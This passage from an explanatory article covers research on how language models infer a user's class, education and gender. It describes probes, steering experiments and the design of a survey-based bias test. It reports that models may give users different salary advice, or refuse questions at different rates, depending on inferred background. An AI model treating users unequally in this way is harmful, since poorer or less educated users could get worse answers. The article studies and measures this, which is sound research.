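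Answers alone don't reveal whether a model has formed any estimate of the user's background. Researchers therefore also look inside open models. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In one of the models Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, the list has 2,880 numbers. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something about the text, such as whether the user is rich or poor, from these numbers. It gives each one a weight and adds up the results:

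score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + constant

P(rich) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The *h*s are the activations and the *w*s are weights that the probe learns from conversations in which the user's status is known. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 2.75 means 94%. The weights form a direction in the space of possible activations, much like the class axis that Kozlowski and colleagues found among words. The further the activations lie along the probe's direction, the richer the user is, according to the probe.

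In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report such directions for users' education, socioeconomic status, age and gender in several open chatbots. Their earlier probes, trained in 2024 on Llama 2 13B, identified education with 96% accuracy and socioeconomic status with 97%.

These accuracies don't show whether Llama had formed an estimate of its user, because the probes might have picked up surface clues in the text. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a program that only counted words and short strings of letters, without any information about Llama, classified the same conversations with 97% accuracy for education and 96% for status. The users were role-played, and their wording made them easy to classify. Real people are probably much harder to classify, judging by the low score of the word-based program in *The AI Gap*, although that program had only single prompts to work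 with.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a stronger test by checking whether probes still work when users don't mention their wealth. They trained probes on four open models using 2,500 messages in which users stated that they were rich or poor. Each message also mentioned someone with different characteristics, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probe had to learn to distinguish the user's wealth from the other person's. They then applied the probes to users who mentioned only an occupation. The wealth estimates rose with the occupation's hourly wage in the United States, with rank correlations of 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen3.

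They also used the 59 items that Kozlowski and colleagues had asked Americans to rate. For pairs of items of the same kind, they checked whether GPT-OSS's estimates ranked the two in the same order as those Americans did. Random guessing would match their order half the time.

| Items a user mentions | Pairs in the same class order as people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | 88.9% |
| Food | 81.8% |
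| Jobs | 78.3% |
| Sports | 71.4% |
| First names | 64.7% |
| Music | 52.6% |
| Clothes | 51.2% |

For this model, a job or a car is therefore a much stronger sign of class than a name. For race, by contrast, the model put every pair of names in the same order as people did. This is another reason a test that uses only names could miss the effects of class. These results don't prove that the model represents the user, because the word "surgeon" may lie close to "rich" in its activations, whoever the surgeon is.

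*What gives you away*, a blog post from August 2026, tests which features of a message change the estimate. The blogger made 520 edited versions of 48 neutral messages about everyday topics, changing one feature in each, and measured how far each edit moved the probes' scores in Llama 3.2 3B. More complex grammar raised the education estimate more than any other change in style, and about as much as an explicit statement about the user. Typos changed the message's education category in 8% of cases, nearly always to a lower one, and writing in lowercase or without punctuation lowered the category in 7%. Expanding "I'm" to "I am" and switching to British spelling had almost no effect.

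For socioeconomic status, the strongest signs were explicit statements, slang and words about price. Adding a luxury term such as "five-star" changed the category in 6 of 10 messages, but adding a budget term such as "cheapest" changed it in 1 of 16. The blogger repeated the test on three larger open models and found a similar pattern of effects, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92.

However, the probes are crude. The gender probe gave a neutral message a 94% chance of coming from a man, and still gave "As a mum of three" about a 50% chance of coming from one. The status and education probes may make similar errors, so changes in their outputs are better evidence of which features matter than of what the model infers about a particular person.

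*Artificial Impressions* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that a model's estimate of its user affects its answers. Probes based on a psychological theory of stereotypes measured a model's impression of a prompt, and these measurements predicted both the quality of the response and how much hedging it contained. This correlation can't show that the impression affected the response, because a confusing prompt could produce both a bad impression and a bad answer. The models reported these impressions inconsistently when asked directly, so asking a chatbot for its impression of a user is a poor substitute for a probe.

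### Changing the estimate

To test for cause and effect, researchers change the activations while the model is writing, a technique known as steering. They add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + *α* × direction

A positive *α* moves the estimate towards "rich" and a negative one towards "poor", while the user's message stays the same. The arithmetic guarantees that the probe's score will change. If the model's answer changes too, the direction affects what the model writes, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot show.

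A model's answer to the same request often changes with signs of the user's social background. The poster version of *What Kind of User Are You* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes dramatic differences. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti shifted a model's guess about where a user's parents came from between Nigeria and France by steering its internal activations along a direction associated with race.

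The clearest result for class concerns salary advice, not political answers. In a follow-up, the same blogger steered three small open models towards a higher estimate of the user's status, and the salaries they recommended rose by 141%. An effect this large could cost a poorer user money, but its size depends on the steering strength *α*, and steering can push activations further than any real message would.

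Larger commercial models may estimate a user's background but make little use of the estimate. The blogger wrote conversations for two users, one who mentioned Aspen and boarding school and another who mentioned double shifts and a cold apartment, and had both ask the same salary question. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second, though it later estimated their incomes at $800,000 to $1 million and about $85,000. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. Recommendations for books and travel, however, did change with signs of the user's gender. The blogger guesses that training discourages models from using such estimates where this would look like discrimination, but not where it would look like catering to personal taste. That is hard to confirm with only a couple of invented users, and it isn't obvious which of the two a tailored answer about taxes would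 look like.

None of these experiments changed a model's estimate of a user's class or education and then measured its political answers. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, comes closest. It used probes to extract information about the opinions of 22 demographic groups from inside the models, and the results matched real answers 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs did. A model may therefore contain more information about a group's politics than its role-played answers suggest. Testing whether it uses that information when it infers that a user belongs to the group would require steering its estimate of the user.

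## Designing a test that tells accuracy from stereotype

Wright and colleagues assigned models social class roles, Wang and colleagues compared the answers models gave in a role with those of real people, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues described the user's education to the model. A single test could do all three, using survey questions that real people have already answered.

### Eight backgrounds and a hundred questions

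To separate education, income and occupation, the test has to combine them in every possible way. Two values of each are enough to start with: a high school diploma or a bachelor's degree, an income of $40,000 or $120,000, and work as an electrician or an office manager. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 backgrounds. The effect of education is then

average answer of the four backgrounds with a degree − average answer of the four without

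Both jobs and both incomes appear equally often with and without a degree, so they can't cause the difference. The same eight backgrounds can also be used to measure the effects of income and job, and to test whether a degree matters more at one income than at the other.

Each job has to make sense with every education and income. Surgeon and cleaner would not work, because nobody becomes a surgeon without a degree. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call this the plausibility constraint, meaning that the more details a scenario specifies, the more likely readers are to find it implausible. The constraint weakens the class contrast in this test, because electricians and office managers are fairly close in class. A larger test should use several manual jobs and several office jobs.

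Each background appears once as a role ("You are an electrician with a bachelor's degree who earns $40,000 a year") and once as a user description ("I am an electrician…"). The difference in the model's answers between backgrounds should equal the difference between real people with those backgrounds when the model is playing a role, and should be zero when the background describes the user.

The test also needs a no-role baseline and, as a control, an irrelevant background such as being born in March or in October. Comparing the two shows how much any role at all shifts the answers. Using several irrelevant details is safer, because models make unexpected connections. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* that changing a simulated person's appetite for risk also changed which colour of phone case the person chose.

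The questions should come from surveys of Americans in a single year, and the prompt should state the country and year. Fifty could be on economic subjects such as taxes and benefits, and fifty on cultural subjects such as immigration and abortion. Researchers should score the two sets separately so that opposite shifts don't cancel out. They should also use five wordings of each background and two orders of the answer options, so that the results don't depend on one phrasing or order. Weeber and colleagues found that results depended on how the prompt described the user.

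These prompts hold income and occupation fixed, so the human comparison has to do the same. Researchers would estimate the human gap between graduates and non-graduates with a regression that includes education, income and occupation, instead of using the raw difference.

### What "no degree" also suggests

Even with income and occupation fixed, the words "no degree" can change what a model assumes about a person's race, region, age and party. Survey experimenters have the same problem with human readers. They vary one detail of a story and would like to attribute any change in the answers to that detail, but this works only if readers' beliefs about the rest of the story stay the same. Dafoe and colleagues call this condition information equivalence. For a degree, it requires

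*B*(degree) = *B*(no degree)

where *B* stands for everything the reader believes about the person's other characteristics.

To test the condition, Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not. The researchers then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, which its present government could not have affected. In the basic version of the story, the two groups' beliefs differed on all ten characteristics. Readers of the "democracy" version thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be an American ally. So if they were less willing to attack it, the reason could have been that they thought it was an ally rather than that it was a democracy.

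Language models also fill in details that the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper and varied the price of 40 products. When the price rose, the model also filled in higher prices for competing products and for the shopper's last purchase. Real people's willingness to buy fell steadily as prices rose, but the simulated shopper's rose before it fell. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, showed simulated people one of two leading statements before a survey question, then asked about their race, citizenship, party and ideology. The mix of answers differed between the two statements, even though reading a statement can't change a person's race.

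Whether such assumptions are a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. Gui and Toubia point out that they are useful for describing which traits occur together but misleading about cause and effect. Real non-graduates differ from graduates in race, age and party, so a model that plays "a person without a degree" should assume some of these differences. It stereotypes only if it assumes larger differences than exist.

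Researchers can check what a model assumes about a person by giving it each background, asking for the person's race, region, age and vote, and comparing the answers with the survey. In 2024, 56% of American voters without a degree chose Trump. If 90% of a model's non-graduates say they voted for him, the model has exaggerated the link between education and party, which probably makes it exaggerate the education gap on other questions too. The check can miss some assumptions. The models that Ren and colleagues tested correctly reported that a person had no colour preference, but the models' colour choices still shifted.

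Stating the missing details in the prompt only partly solves the problem. When Dafoe and colleagues stated the country's alliances and trade, beliefs about alliances and trade became more similar, but beliefs about religion, race and region did not. Lin and colleagues found that adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the differences in several models, while adding religion and details chosen for the specific question reduced them.

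Adding a detail to the prompt can make the test worse if it strengthens the link between the label and another trait. In the United States, the gap between graduates and non-graduates in support for Trump is wider among white voters than among all voters. Adding "white" to every prompt would therefore hold race fixed but make "no degree" a stronger sign of party.

Dafoe and colleagues had more success with stories in which chance decided the detail. In one, a fragile democracy either survived because an assassin's bullet hit the president in the shoulder or became a dictatorship because it hit him in the head. Readers of the two versions held much more similar beliefs about the country's past. A prompt about education could say that a university gave out its last places by lottery and that the person won or lost. Gui and Toubia's similar remedy is to tell the model how the experiment works,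 including that the researchers vary the detail. This improved the results of every model they tested.

A lottery would answer a narrower question, though, because it concerns people who applied to university and nearly got in, and they may differ from most people without degrees. It is therefore better for measuring the effect a model assigns to a degree than for testing how accurately it describes non-graduates.

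### Taking out the presumed politics

The test should vary ideology separately from class, because party and ideology affect political answers much more than class does. Each background should appear three times, once with no ideology, once with "liberal" and once with "conservative". The study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had no version without ideology, since every biography it used stated a political position.

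A neutral description such as "no political leaning" would probably not stop the model from assuming one. Ren and colleagues ran 477 simulated decisions on each of five open models to check whether changing one trait affected an unrelated choice. The choice shifted in at most 3.6% of cases when the prompt stated a clear preference about the unrelated matter, but in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, when it said the person had no preference. These preferences were about colours and sounds, and "moderate" is more of a position than "no preference", but it is still safer to test stated political leanings in both directions.

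Surveys record people's ideology, so researchers can divide the human gap in the same way as the model's. In the invented figures below, a positive number means that people with a degree gave more liberal answers on a five-point scale. For simplicity, the survey has no moderates, and the average shown is the gap there would be if each level of education had equal numbers of liberals and conservatives.

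| Invented gap between degree and no degree | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology not stated | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both liberal | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Both conservative | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average with ideology stated | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Part that disappears | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The model's gap between graduates and non-graduates is 0.30 points too wide when the prompt gives no ideology, but only 0.05 points too wide when it does. The model's estimate of the difference between liberals with and without degrees is nearly right, so most of the exaggeration seems to come from the politics it assumes graduates and non-graduates have.

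The remaining 0.20 cannot be attributed to class alone, because "no degree" still suggests race, region and religion. Stating the ideology can widen the gap between what the model assumes about graduates and non-graduates. Education divides white voters far more than Black voters, so the word "liberal" is stronger evidence about a non-graduate's race than about a graduate's.

Ideology may also be partly a result of education. If university makes some people more liberal, the part of the gap that disappears includes a real effect of going to university, and the remainder understates that effect. A strong label can also reduce a model's response to a weaker one. When Ren and colleagues stated a preference for muted colours, one model kept only 82% of its response to the person's appetite for risk, although the researchers had not wanted that response to change. The word "conservative" might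 reduce a model's response to education or income in the same way.

Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment on welfare and found that the effect of a label is hard to isolate. Participants read about an applicant named Emily or Latoya, and some also read an assessment of her as a worker, which was meant to remove assumptions about her work ethic. The assessment made many beliefs about the two women more alike. But participants' beliefs about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child still differed depending on her name, so a remaining difference in support could not be attributed to race alone.

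### How many questions are enough

The effect of a background varies from question to question, so an average over a few questions can be misleading. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample of all the questions that researchers could have asked. If the effect has a standard deviation of *s* across questions, the standard error of its average over *n* questions is

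standard error = *s* / √*n*

If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.5 / √20 = 0.11 points with 20 questions and 0.05 with 100. The smallest effect that a test can reliably detect is about 2.8 times the standard error. This multiplier adds 1.96, for a significance test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of passing it. The smallest detectable effect is therefore about 0.31 points with 20 questions and 0.14 with 100.

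It may seem cheaper to ask 20 questions many times. But repetition removes only the randomness in a model's replies. If each question gets *K* answers,

standard error = √[(variance between questions + variance between replies / *K*) / *n*]

Suppose both variances are 0.25, so that each corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
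|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 20 | no limit | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 100 | no limit | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Asking 100 questions once each is more informative than asking 20 questions ten times each, even though it produces half as many answers. With enough repetition, researchers would know exactly how a model responds to those 20 questions, but if 15 of them were about immigration, researchers would still know little about how it responds to questions about taxes. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness, because this can increase the differences between questions.

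The standard deviation of 0.5 points is an assumption. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' multiple-choice results imply a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.7 points for the effects of loaded wording, across averages for each topic and country. Single questions probably vary more than such averages, but the effects of a weak cue like education may vary less than those of loaded wording. The largest effect of education they found, relative to secondary schooling, was 0.14 points, which a test with 100 questions could only just detect. Detecting an effect of 0.05 points would take nearly 800 questions with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the 50 economic questions alone, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.20 points.

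These calculations require comparing answers question by question. A model may support abortion rights more than tax rises in every role, and subtracting one role's answer from another's on the same question removes that difference. The ten versions of each question (five wordings in two option orders) also have to count as one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues allowed for repeated questions and biographies, their standard errors typically almost tripled.

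Three traits, two placements and two sets of questions make 12 comparisons. If no background had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Researchers can correct for this with standard methods, and software such as *evalci* (2026) applies them to every comparison at once. They should also run the baseline twice and compare the two runs. If the procedure shows a difference between them, its other findings are doubtful.

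Each model would answer about 53,000 prompts, about a sixth of the number Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave each model in their biography experiment. The test would have 53 conditions: 48 from combining eight backgrounds with three versions of ideology and two placements, four from combining two controls with two placements, and the baseline. Each condition would use 100 questions, with ten versions of each.

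### Reading the results

The possible results support different meanings of bias, and most leave another explanation open.

| Result | What it says about bias | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In roles, the model gap matches the human gap | No sign that the model misrepresents this difference | The model may be equally wrong about both groups, or may have memorised published survey results |
| In roles, the gap is too large | The model misrepresents the groups by exaggerating | The label may have implied a party or race, or the researchers may have kept only the most probable answers |
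| In roles, the gap is too small or reversed | The model misrepresents the groups by flattening or reversing | The label may have been too weak, or the human gap may be a chance result of a small survey |
| The role shifts answers but the user description does not | No sign of unequal treatment; the role shift is a bias only if it misses the human figures | The effect on users may be too small for the number of questions |
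| Both shift answers | Unequal treatment, if users with different backgrounds get different answers | The model may have taken "I am" as an instruction to play the user |
| Refusals differ between backgrounds | Unequal treatment of users, or a missing portrait of one group in roles | A single word or topic may trigger the refusals |

None of these results measures a model's default lean. To measure that, researchers would compare the no-role baseline with the average survey answer or another standard of neutrality.

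Some of the rival explanations can be tested. If a survey took place after a model's training data ended, the model can't have memorised the results. Public opinion may have moved since then, but gaps between groups can be more stable than each group's level of support, as the education gap among white voters was from 2024 to 2026. If the prompts also include a person's earlier answers, the reassigned-profile test can show whether an accurate gap comes from the label alone.

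To find out whether a model has mistaken a user description for a role to play, researchers can add "Give your own answer, not the one I would give" to some of the prompts. If the answers still differ between users with and without degrees, a misunderstanding is unlikely. The shift has little to do with class if users with irrelevant backgrounds, such as being born in March or October, get the same answers as each other, and those answers are as far from the baseline as the answers for electricians and office managers.

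Researchers need to account for refusals even when they are not the main result. Suppose a model answers 95 of the 100 questions for users with a degree and 70 for users without one. The two averages then cover different sets of questions. Researchers should compare opinions only on the questions the model answered for both, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did for liberals and conservatives, and report the 25-point difference in refusals separately.
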